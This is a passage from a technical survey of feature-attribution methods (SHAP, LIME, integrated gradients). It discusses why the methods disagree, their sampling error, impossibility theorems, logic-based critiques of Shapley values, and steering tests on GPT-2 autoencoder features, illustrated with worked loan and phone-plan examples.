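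In the final part of the study, 25 people, including 12 from the interviews, saw five pairs of explanations that the researchers had selected for strong disagreement. Participants chose KernelSHAP in 67% of the disagreements involving it, compared with 7% for gradient-times-input. Their main reasons, none of which involved checking the scores against the model, were a method's theory or recent publication, a match with their own intuition, and a belief that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data.

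The study found that 86% of respondents used ad hoc rules or didn't know how to resolve disagreements in their own work, but this figure is based on only 14 people. Seven relied on personal rules of thumb, five had no clear method, and two proposed a measure such as fidelity to the model.

### Newer architectures

Recent studies use larger models, but they mostly compare explanations with an outside standard instead of with each other. *HiLRP* (2026) tested 14 methods on 10 architectures and found no earlier method that was reliable on every family of vision transformers, which split an image into patches and relate the patches through attention. This is partly because many methods make assumptions about a network's layers. Grad-CAM, for example, needs a map of image locations near the end of the network, and layer-wise relevance propagation needs a suitable rule for every type of layer.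 The paper proposes a competing method, so its findings about the others need independent confirmation.

The same paper examined faithfulness correlation, a common test that removes random groups of features and correlates the change in output with each group's total score. Wherever the test gave a value, that value was indistinguishable from noise, so the test could not show which method was better.

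Cedro and Chlebus (2026), in *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, applied five attribution methods to 11 networks with up to 303 million parameters. They measured how well the attribution scores matched regions people had marked in chest X-rays and pet photographs. In most comparisons, larger models did no better. Some models predicted well even though almost none of the positive scores fell inside the marked region. The model may have used something outside the region, or the attribution method may have missed what it used. In one of the X-ray datasets, the marked regions cover only 1.4% of the image on average, so random scores would also fall almost entirely outside them.

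Agreement can be much higher when the methods explain the same quantity under the same conditions. Integrated gradients and Shapley values nearly matched in one of Stiller and colleagues' tests, and they are identical for Xie and Al-Moubayed's linear probe. But in Hentschel's tests, changing only the reference could change which pixel ranked as most important.

A comparison of methods should also apply them to the same trained model. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) instead applies SHAP to different models that make the same predictions, and studies why their explanations differ. The explanations can differ and still be correct, since two models may reach the same answer from different features.

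### Eight methods as local approximations

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, explain disagreement by writing eight methods in one form. Each method fits a simple model g to the target γ near the explicand xᵉ:

g* = the g that minimises E[ℓ(γ, g, xᵉ, ξ)].

Here ξ is a random change to the explicand, and the loss ℓ measures how badly g matches γ after that change. For all eight methods, g is linear and its weights are the scores. The methods differ in the loss and in the inputs they sample, which Han and colleagues call the neighbourhood.

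| Method | Neighbourhood | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | xᵉ plus Gaussian noise that shrinks to zero | Gradient matching |
| SmoothGrad | xᵉ plus Gaussian noise | Gradient matching |
| C-LIME, a variant of LIME | xᵉ plus Gaussian noise | Squared error |
| Gradient-times-input | α·xᵉ, with α close to 1 | Gradient matching |
| Integrated gradients | α·xᵉ, with α uniform from 0 to 1 | Gradient matching |
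| Occlusion | One feature at a time set to zero | Squared error, for the change in output |
| LIME | Subsets of features, weighted by closeness to xᵉ | Squared error |
| KernelSHAP | Subsets of features, weighted by the Shapley kernel | Squared error |

Gradient matching uses the squared distance between the gradients of γ and g with respect to the random change. A linear g has a constant gradient, so the best g has the average gradient of γ as its weights. For integrated gradients in the loan model, this average is again (1, 1.5, 5.5). DeepLIFT doesn't fit the framework because it violates implementation invariance.

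Han and colleagues also prove a "no free lunch" theorem. However well an explanation fits one neighbourhood, there is another where its largest loss is at least D, the smallest worst-case loss that any g of the chosen kind can achieve over all inputs. They prove this by finding the input where the explanation's loss is largest and taking the line from the explicand to that input as the new neighbourhood.

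In the loan model, any additive explanation is wrong by at least 0.75 for some applicant, even if its constant term can take any value. The Shapley explanation is wrong by up to 1.5.

The theorem requires a loss that is zero only when g matches γ, up to a constant for gradient matching. It matters only if γ lies outside the class of simple models. If γ is linear, D is zero and one explanation can fit everywhere. The theorem is also weaker than its name suggests, because the neighbourhood where an explanation fits poorly may extend to inputs that nobody cares about, and different neighbourhoods can produce the same scores. For example, integrated gradients and KernelSHAP use different neighbourhoods and losses but agree exactly on the loan model's log-odds.

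To choose among methods, Han and colleagues require that an explanation of a linear model recover the model. With a reference of zero, the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and C-LIME return the weights wᵢ, while the other five methods return wᵢxᵢ. They therefore recommend the first three for continuous data, along with versions of integrated gradients and gradient-times-input that omit the multiplication by the input. This recommendation depends on their goal of approximating the function, and an investor who wants to know where the capital came from needs wᵢxᵢ instead.

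### Separating the causes of disagreement

*GRANITE* (2026) traces disagreement to how methods handle interactions and dependence between features. Sarpong and Commey trace many disagreements to the value function, the reference, the path, the distribution of altered inputs, and the rule for passing scores back through a network. Methods can also disagree because they explain different targets or because their calculations are inaccurate. A user can separate these causes by matching the target, then the reference and removal rule, and then how the methods divide interactions among features, after which any remaining difference is estimation error.

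Suppose one analyst explains the loan applicant's log-odds with Shapley values, using (0,0,0) as the reference, and reports (1, 1.5, 5.5). A second analyst explains the probability with five-step integrated gradients, using (0,1,0) as the reference. The table changes the second analyst's settings one at a time.

| Second analyst's scores | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original settings | 0.04 | 0 | 0.26 |
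| Target changed to log-odds | 1 | 0 | 7 |
| Reference also changed to (0,0,0) | 1 | 1.8 | 5.8 |
| Number of steps also increased | 1 | 1.5 | 5.5 |

The log-odds are multilinear here, so both methods split each interaction equally among its features, and the difference in the third row must be estimation error. For other targets, one can keep the split the same by estimating a single quantity in two ways, such as computing Shapley values with KernelSHAP and with random feature orders.

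The order of these steps can change how much of the disagreement is due to each cause. If both analysts had explained the probability with (0,0,0) as the reference, the methods would have divided the interactions among the features differently.

The same checks apply to a single method. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), a study of flood detection in radar images, notes that one method can give conflicting explanations when its settings change.

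GRANITE reduces disagreement by dividing the data into regions where interactions or dependence are weak. For example, the log-odds for loan applicants with a steady income are 4 + x₁ + 3·x₂, which has no interaction term. If the reference also comes from this region, the methods can attribute all 3 points to freedom from debt and zero to income. They agree because the applicant and the reference both have a steady income, so the comparison no longer measures what income contributes.

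Methods' scores also can differ less when the target is nearly linear. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, show that methods satisfying completeness, linearity and the dummy axiom score each feature as the gradient times the feature's change, plus a remainder. They bound the remainder by L·d·M/2, where M measures the target's largest curvature and L limits how much the scores can change when the target's values change slightly.

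Integrated gradients has no such limit, unlike baseline Shapley, which uses only a fixed set of the target's values. Adding ε·sin(k(x₁ − x₂)) to a target changes its value by at most ε but adds kε to the integrated-gradients score of x₁ at (1,1), and k can be arbitrarily large. The broader conclusion still holds for integrated gradients, because low curvature keeps the gradient nearly constant along the line from the baseline to the input. Krishna and colleagues' results fit this pattern, since disagreement for neural networks was similar to or stronger than disagreement for logistic regression.

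### Sampling error in Shapley values

Thirty features have about a billion subsets, so most software estimates Shapley values from a sample. In the loan model, income adds 7 in half of the orders and 4 in the other half. The average of income's contribution over n random orders has a standard error of 1.5/√n, which is 0.15 for 100 orders. Halving the error takes four times as many orders.

Sampling error can change the ranking. With ten random orders, freedom from debt scores below history with the bank in about 17% of runs, although its true score is higher. With 100 orders, this happens in fewer than one run in a thousand. Features with similar scores need more samples to rank reliably, and if two runs rank them differently, both may still be working as intended.

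*Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) proves that KernelSHAP is consistent, meaning its estimates converge to the Shapley values as the sample grows. The paper also introduces an unbiased version, whose estimates are correct on average for any sample size. In 250 runs on one prediction from census data, the original had almost no bias and much less variance than the unbiased version, so it was more accurate.

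For example, when a model is additive, the sampled outputs fit a linear function perfectly, so KernelSHAP recovers the exact Shapley values once it has enough different subsets. Estimates from the unbiased version of KernelSHAP still vary from sample to sample.

Those results left open how large KernelSHAP's error could be after a finite number of samples. In *A Unified Framework for Provably Efficient Algorithms to Estimate Shapley Values*, Chen, Seshadri and colleagues (NeurIPS 2025) proved high-probability bounds on the error at a given sample size, rather than only eventual convergence, for a family of estimators that includes KernelSHAP and its unbiased version. To their knowledge, these are the first theoretical guarantees for KernelSHAP. In tests on decision trees, where they could calculate the exact values, their estimators had low error with modest numbers of samples.

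The guarantees cover sampling with and without replacement. The loan model, for example, has six subsets between the empty set and the full set. Six draws without replacement always cover all six and give the exact answer, but six draws with replacement, with each subset equally likely, cover them all only about 1.5% of the time.

These bounds limit how far an estimate can be from the Shapley values of the user's value function. They don't ensure that the reference is suitable or that the value function is free of error. For example, if half of all loan applicants have each advantage, independently of the others, the standard deviation of their log-odds is about 3. The average log-odds of a random sample of 100 reference applicants then has a standard error of 0.3, which sampling more feature subsets can't reduce.

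The completeness gap, the difference between the sum of the scores and the actual change in the target, can't be used to detect sampling error in these estimators. The contributions in every feature order sum to 8, so their averages do too, however few orders we use. KernelSHAP constrains the scores to have the correct sum. *Adalina* (2026) restates the formula for unbiased KernelSHAP, in which each feature starts with an equal share of the total and the sampled corrections sum to zero. Repeating the calculation with new samples is a better check because it shows how much each score varies.

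### Too few integration steps

For integrated gradients, the completeness gap is more useful. With ten steps at α = 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, the scores for the applicant's probability of repayment sum to 0.436, but the probability rises by 0.500. The sum falls short because the steps miss part of the steep rise near the reference. For a smooth target, this rule's error is roughly inversely proportional to the number of steps, so 100 steps leave a gap of about 0.006.

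A large gap shows that at least one score is wrong, but scores can also be wrong when the gap is small. For example, the target x₁·x₂² − x₁²·x₂ is zero along the whole line from the reference (0,0) to the explicand (1,1). The correct scores are −1/3 and 1/3, but a single step at the explicand gives −1 and 1. These also sum to zero, so the gap is zero even though each score is three times the correct size. Doubling the number of steps and comparing the individual scores would expose the error.

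### Insertion and deletion tests

Once calculation errors are small, researchers often use insertion and deletion tests to choose between methods that still disagree. The deletion test removes features from the explicand in order of their scores, and the insertion test adds them to the reference in the same order. A good ranking gives a small area under the deletion curve and a large area under the insertion curve. Both tests use only the ranking, so they can't show whether a score should be 3 or 5.

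They also need a removal rule, and the choice of rule can determine which ranking performs best. In the loan model, scores against the reference (0,0,0) rank the features 3, 2, 1, while those against (0,1,0) rank them 3, 1, 2. The table shows the area under the insertion curve for both rankings, with straight lines between points and a total width of 1.

| Ranking | Test starts from (0,0,0) | Test starts from (0,1,0) |
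|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 1, from scores against (0,0,0) | 5.00 | 6.00 |
| 3, 1, 2, from scores against (0,1,0) | 4.33 | 6.33 |

Each ranking scores better than the other when the test uses the reference that produced it. Even with the same reference, the two tests can disagree. If deletion replaces features with their values from (0,0,0), the ranking 3, 1, 2 scores better, with an area of 1.67 against 2.00. Removing income first also removes its joint effect with freedom from debt, so removing freedom from debt next does not change the output.

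Han and colleagues found the same dependence in a neural network that predicts life expectancy from 20 features. They altered the features each method ranked lowest in 100 test cases, and rated methods higher the less the prediction changed. In each test, the best methods were those that use the same kind of change themselves. LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, integrated gradients and gradient-times-input did best when features were set to zero, and SmoothGrad and the plain gradient did best when Gaussian noise was added.

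A method can gain a similar advantage when the evaluation measures the same quantity the method targets, as when COCOA came first on the similarity measure it was designed to explain. Using several removal rules shows whether a method's lead depends on one of them. But the output may still fall sharply more because the altered input is unlike the training data than because the missing feature is important.

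## Do the scores show what happens when a feature changes?

The function f(t) = 3t − 2t² returns 0 at the reference t = 0 and 1 at the explicand t = 1, so any attribution method that satisfies completeness gives t a score of +1. But the slope of f is 3 − 4t, which is −1 at the explicand, so a small increase in t lowers the output. The function rises until t = 0.75 and then falls, while the score measures the net change in output from the reference to the explicand.

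The loan model's scores also don't show what happens when a feature changes. Take an applicant with a long history at the bank, other debts and no steady income, (1,0,0), whose log-odds are 1. Against the reference (0,0,0), the scores are (1, 0, 0). Income scores zero because it equals its reference value, yet a steady income would add 4 to the log-odds, and paying off the debts as well would bring the increase to 7 in total. The scores account for how the applicant differs from the reference. An applicant who wants to know what to change needs a different comparison, which researchers call recourse.

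Completeness does give the exact effect of a change if that change is the only difference between the reference and the explicand. For example, to find the effect of lowering t from 1 to 0.9, a user can set the reference to 0.9. The score is then f(1) − f(0.9) = 1 − 1.08 = −0.08, so the reduction would raise the output by 0.08.

### The impossibility theorem

The opening example is a small case of a general result that Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, prove for complete and linear methods, including integrated gradients and SHAP. Suppose someone sees the scores and has to decide whether a small increase in a feature would raise or lower the output. Call their decision rule a test. Its sensitivity is the lowest probability of a correct answer among all the models whose output would rise, and its specificity is the lowest among all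 those whose output would fall. A test that ignores the scores and answers "rise" with probability p has a sensitivity of p and a specificity of 1 − p, which sum to 1. The theorem is that every test based on the scores satisfies

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1,

so none can improve on guessing in the worst case.

Linearity matters here for models that are sums of single-feature functions, g₁(x₁) + … + g_d(x_d). Each feature's score must equal the one it would get if its own function were the whole model. Integrated gradients and marginal Shapley values meet this condition, though conditional Shapley values may not if the features are correlated. Completeness then fixes the score of feature j as

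φⱼ = gⱼ(xᵉⱼ) − E[gⱼ(Xⱼ)],

where X is drawn from the references. This formula contains the function's value at the explicand and its average over the references, but nothing about its slope.

The proof also needs a moderately rich class of models, in which a model's behaviour near the explicand can be chosen separately from its behaviour elsewhere. At least one reference must lie outside the small region that the question concerns. One can then take two models that behave in opposite ways near the explicand and change how one behaves farther away until its scores match the other's. Any test based on the scores gives the same answer for both models, so it is wrong about one.

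With a reference of 0 and an explicand of 1, quadratic functions are already rich enough. The function

f(t) = c·t + (s − c)·t·(t − 1)

has a score of c and a slope of s at the explicand, for any c and s. Choosing c = 1 and s = −1 gives 3t − 2t², while c = s = 1 gives f(t) = t. Both functions have a score of +1, and they also have the same outputs at the reference and the explicand, so knowing those outputs doesn't help. Linear models are not rich enough, because their slope is the score divided by the feature's change. Neural networks easily are.

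Bilodeau and colleagues apply the result to describing local behaviour, recourse and the search for spurious features. A spurious feature might be a hospital's mark in the corner of an X-ray, which a developer wants the model to ignore. With c = 0 and s = 5, the score is zero although the output is sensitive to the feature. With c = 1 and s = 0, the score is +1 although a tiny change has almost no effect. Adding a flat stretch around the explicand would remove even that effect. So neither a zero score nor a large one shows whether the model responds to the mark near this X-ray.

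Sarpong and Commey summarise the theorem as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once. The theorem is instead about what can be learned from the scores of a method such as integrated gradients, which satisfies both completeness and linearity.

Some requirements do conflict, such as useful advice and stability. Suppose a model approves applicants when t is at most −1 or at least 1, and an applicant can change t by no more than 1. At t = 0.1, only an increase leads to approval, and at t = −0.1, only a decrease does. For its sign to show the right direction, the score must be positive in the first case and negative in the second. A score that varies continuously with the explicand must then be zero somewhere between them, where it gives no direction even though the applicant could still gain approval by changing t.

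### How much the theorem rules out

The theorem shows that a neural network could have misleading scores, but not how often trained networks do. The scores would be more informative if the curvature of f were limited. If the slope of f changes at a rate of at most M between t = 0 and t = 1, the slope at t = 1 differs from the score by at most M/2. A score of +1 would then guarantee that the output is rising at t = 1 if M is below 2. In the opening example M is 4, the smallest value that allows a score of +1 with a slope of −1. The guarantee requires a known M, and no finite M holds across the kinks in a ReLU network, where the slope jumps.

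A defender of attribution can also object that the theorem tests the scores for something they aren't meant to measure. The slope would have been the wrong answer for the investor who asked where the capital came from. This is a good defence of the scores, but it doesn't justify the common habit of using them to decide what to change.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task first and then running the model repeatedly on the inputs that the task concerns. They find that this can outperform many attribution methods that are more complicated. The applicant at (1,0,0) could try the application with a steady income and see the log-odds rise from 1 to 5. To check whether a feature has any noticeable effect in a region, one can sample inputs there at random. If the output changes noticeably in 5% of the region, the chance that 60 random queries all miss that part is less than 5%.

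Testing combinations with direct queries can take too many queries when many features may change together. With 30 yes-or-no features, there are 4,060 ways to change three of them and about 30 million ways to change ten. Attribution scores might help choose which combinations to test first, but direct queries would still be needed to confirm the effect.

### Changing the input or changing the world

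Someone querying the model can change a single input, but an applicant or a patient has to change something in the world, which may alter several inputs at once. For this reason, Sarpong and Commey separate attribution from causal analysis. They describe most attributions as associations relative to a reference distribution, and say these attributions become causal only under assumptions about how the data arose.

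Suppose a scanner reading x₁ is the sum of a signal from a tumour and background radiation, and x₂ measures the background alone. The model returns x₁ − x₂. Raising the entry for x₂ by 1 lowers the output by 1, and with a reference of zero, the score for x₂ is −x₂, which correctly describes the model. But if a doctor reduced the real background radiation, both readings would fall equally and the output wouldn't change. The background is unrelated to the tumour, and x₂ receives a score because the model uses it to subtract the background from x₁.

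### Irrelevant features with high scores

Joao Marques-Silva and Xuanxiang Huang criticise Shapley scores from the standpoint of logic, asking which features guarantee the prediction. An abductive explanation is a set of features that, when fixed at the explicand's values, forces the model to return the same prediction whatever values the other features take. No feature can be dropped from the set without losing this guarantee. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one such set, and irrelevant otherwise. Changing an irrelevant feature alone never changes the prediction.

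An invented phone company charges customers on its flat plan 3 dollars a month. Other customers pay 4 dollars if they use their phones heavily and nothing if they don't. The explicand is a heavy user on the flat plan, so the price is 3 dollars regardless of usage. If all four kinds of customer are equally common, the expected prices are as follows.

| Known features | Expected price |
|---|---|
| none | 2.5 |
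| heavy use | 3.5 |
| flat plan | 3 |
| both | 3 |

Heavy use adds 1 dollar if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0.5. The flat plan adds 0.5 if it comes first and subtracts 0.5 if it comes second, so its value is 0. All the credit therefore goes to heavy use, which is irrelevant, and none to the flat plan, the only relevant feature. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows that exact Shapley values can fail in each of these ways, so estimation error is not the cause.

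The choice between marginal and conditional removal doesn't matter here because the two features are independent. Using a fixed reference doesn't solve the problem either. If the reference is a light user without the plan, who pays nothing, the Shapley values are 2 for usage and 1 for the plan. Integrated gradients gives the same scores because the price is multilinear, 4x₁ + 3x₂ − 4x₁x₂.

The problem also occurs in models with yes-or-no outputs. In *Explainability is NOT a Game*, Marques-Silva and Huang (2023) use a decision tree with four binary features and an explicand whose features are all 0, for which the tree returns 0. The only abductive explanation is {2, 3, 4}, and changing any one of these features changes the prediction. Feature 1 is irrelevant, but it has the largest absolute Shapley value.

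A simple rule reproduces this pattern. Let the output be 1 if feature 1 is 0 and exactly one of the other three features is 1, and 0 otherwise. If all inputs are equally likely, the Shapley values at (0,0,0,0) are about 0.172 for feature 1 and −0.120 for each of the others. Fixing feature 1 at 0 makes an output of 1 more likely when at least one other feature is unknown, but has no effect once the other three are fixed at 0.

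*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that, for any number of variables, there are yes-or-no functions whose Shapley values rank an irrelevant feature above a relevant one. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) constructs more classifiers where an irrelevant feature has the largest absolute score. These results establish that such functions exist, but the 2023 paper leaves the question of how common they are to further research.

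### A repair that keeps the Shapley formula

In *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024), Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva conclude that the value function is at fault. They keep the Shapley formula but replace the expected output with value functions based on whether the prediction stays the same. For numerical outputs, they treat two outputs as the same if they differ by no more than a chosen threshold.

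One way to use this idea is to let v(S) be the probability that the prediction stays the same when the features in S are fixed. In the phone example, this probability is 1/2 with no features fixed, 1/2 with only heavy use fixed, and 1 whenever the plan is fixed. The scores are then 0 for usage and 1/2 for the plan, as one would want. The four-feature rule shows that this choice of v is not enough. The prediction there is 0, so the probability of the same prediction is 1 minus the expected output. Every score therefore changes sign but keeps its size, and feature 1 still has the largest score in absolute value.

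A stricter value function gives a set of features the value 1 if fixing them guarantees the prediction, and 0 otherwise. The Shapley-Shubik index in voting theory works the same way, with winning coalitions in place of sets that guarantee the prediction. The scores become 0 for usage and 1 for the plan, and (0, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3) for the four-feature rule.

This works for every model. Suppose adding feature i turns an insufficient set into a sufficient one. Dropping unnecessary features from the larger set eventually leaves an abductive explanation, which must contain i because the set without i was insufficient. So only relevant features can get credit, and each of them gets some, because removing a feature from an abductive explanation leaves an insufficient set. No score is negative, because fixing more features can't make a sufficient set insufficient.

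Létoffé and colleagues report that their new definition avoids all the known unsatisfactory cases. They also propose a small change to existing SHAP software that removes some of the problems, with a negligible effect on its speed.

The repair changes what the scores mean. With the stricter function, they add up to 1 instead of the change in the target, and they don't show the direction or size of a feature's effect. For the loan applicant at (1,1,1), guaranteeing log-odds of exactly 8 requires all three features, so each scores 1/3, even though income adds far more than history with the bank. If results within 1 point count as the same, income and freedom from debt are sufficient. Each then scores 1/2 and history scores 0, so whether a feature counts as relevant can depend on the threshold.

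Guarantees are also harder to compute than averages, because they must hold for every possible input. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, describe finding an abductive explanation by trying to drop each feature in turn. Each attempt needs a solver to check whether any input would break the guarantee. This is now practical for random forests and boosted trees, but such methods are still hard to scale to larger models.

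### What a defender of SHAP can answer

*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) anticipates two objections to the critique: that there are other definitions of Shapley values, and that the counterexamples are small, artificial classifiers. The first objection is correct, and the repair itself relies on a different value function, but the fixed-reference scores for the phone company show that some of the usual alternatives have the same problem. The second objection is about how often the problem arises, which the existence proofs don't establish.

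A stronger defence is that relevance and contribution are different things. On Merrick and Taly's contrastive reading, 0.5 for heavy use and 0 for the flat plan are both reasonable scores. Someone who knows only that a customer is a heavy user should expect a higher bill than average. The flat plan raises the bills of light users and lowers those of heavy users, and the two effects cancel here.

Each side answers its own question correctly. The critics' examples still matter in practice, because a customer who saw these scores would probably use the phone less to save money, and the bill would stay at 3 dollars.

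### A test inside GPT-2

In a language model, researchers can change an internal feature and measure the effect directly. Xie and Al-Moubayed did this for 116 sparse-autoencoder features in GPT-2 Small, which they had scored by explaining a probe that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. In a test called steering, they added a small amount to a feature's strength at the last token of a sentence and measured the change in GPT-2's logit for "wonderful" minus its logit for "awful". They compared each result with a run in which the autoencoder rewrote the activations with the features unchanged, so that the autoencoder's own errors would not count as an effect.

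For the neural-network probe, the methods agreed fairly well on which features had the largest scores. The rank correlations were 0.80 between integrated gradients and the gradient multiplied by the feature's change, 0.62 between integrated gradients and SHAP, and 0.42 between SHAP and the gradient multiplied by the feature's change. The methods' scores correlated much less with the effects of steering.

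| Probe and scores | Correlation with size of effect | Correlation with signed effect |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, all three methods | 0.256 | −0.054 |
| Linear probe, weights alone | 0.096 | 0.410 |
| Neural network, SHAP | 0.279 | −0.157 |
| Neural network, integrated gradients | 0.278 | −0.046 |
| Neural network, gradient times change | 0.197 | −0.031 |

After a correction for the number of tests, only 0.256, 0.410, 0.279 and 0.278 were statistically significant. SHAP's scores therefore gave some indication of which features had large effects, but did not reliably show the direction of those effects. Xie and Al-Moubayed conclude that agreement between methods is not evidence that the scores match causal effects. That conclusion is sound even without the experiment, because methods that share a target and a reference can agree with one another without measuring causal effects.

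The low correlations with signed effects may be partly due to averaging. Xie and Al-Moubayed averaged each feature's signed scores over 2,000 sentences before comparing them with the effects. For the linear probe, this average is the feature's weight times the difference between the feature's mean strength in those sentences and in the 100 reference sentences. Both samples come from the same collection of reviews, so the size and sign of the difference are mostly due to chance. The probe's weights don't depend on this difference, which may be why they predicted the direction of the effect much better.

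Scores for single sentences are a fairer test of local attribution than averaged scores. In 100 sentences, Xie and Al-Moubayed set features to zero and compared the effects with each sentence's own SHAP scores. Among features active in the sentence, the average correlation with the signed effect was 0.144 for the linear probe and 0.094 for the neural network, compared with −0.311 and −0.438 for the averaged scores. The single-sentence scores were better at showing direction, but still weak. For the size of the effect, the averaged scores did better with the neural network (0.371 against 0.077).

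### Inserted and deleted words

Xie and Al-Moubayed also made 200 pairs of sentences with a known change in sentiment. In 100 pairs, they deleted the only positive or negative word. In the other 100, they added a clause such as "it was" followed by a positive or negative word. They checked whether features whose strength had changed received higher scores than randomly chosen ones. They measured this with AUROC, the probability that a changed feature ranks above an unchanged one, which is 0.5 by chance.

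SHAP scored 0.792 for insertions and 0.520 for deletions. GPT-2's logits moved in the expected direction in 70% of insertions and 77% of deletions, so the model did respond to deletions. Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that a deletion spreads its effect over many features, each of which changes too little to detect.

The choice of reference may also contribute. In the earlier example, a feature with a weight of 2 and an average strength of 0.1 scores −0.2 when it is inactive. If a positive word raises its strength to 3, it scores 2·(3 − 0.1) = 5.8. Deleting the word returns the score to −0.2, a small number that doesn't show that anything was removed, because it compares the shorter sentence with an average review rather than with the original sentence. Using the original sentence as the reference would reveal the deletion, but the scores would then be proportional to the changes they are being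 tested on finding, so Xie and Al-Moubayed avoided it.

The two kinds of edit also differ in position. An inserted word always comes just before the end of the sentence, where Xie and Al-Moubayed read the features, while a deleted word may have been anywhere, so insertions may be easier to detect. The AUROC for insertions was also 0.792 when they used scores averaged over 2,000 other sentences, so the result doesn't show that SHAP located the change in a particular sentence.

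### Explaining one system and testing another

The scores explained the probe, but the interventions were measured on GPT-2's logits, so even a perfect explanation of the probe could fail this test. The linear probe gives a rough idea of how much this mismatch matters. Adding one unit to a feature changes the probe's output by exactly the feature's weight, so the weights give the right sign for every steering effect on the probe. But their correlation with the signed effects on GPT-2 was only 0.410. Some of the gap therefore exists before any attribution method is applied. Repeating the interventions on the probe would show how much of the gap remains without the mismatch.

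The *Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark* (2025) comes closer to such a matched test. One of its two tracks intervenes on a language model to test methods for finding the components and connections that the same model needs for a task. Attribution-based methods and methods that learn which components to keep were among the best. The other track tests methods for finding the internal variables that a model uses, such as an intermediate result in a calculation. Sparse-autoencoder features did no better than ordinary neurons on this track. The weak results in GPT-2 Small could therefore be due to the autoencoder's features as well as to the scores.
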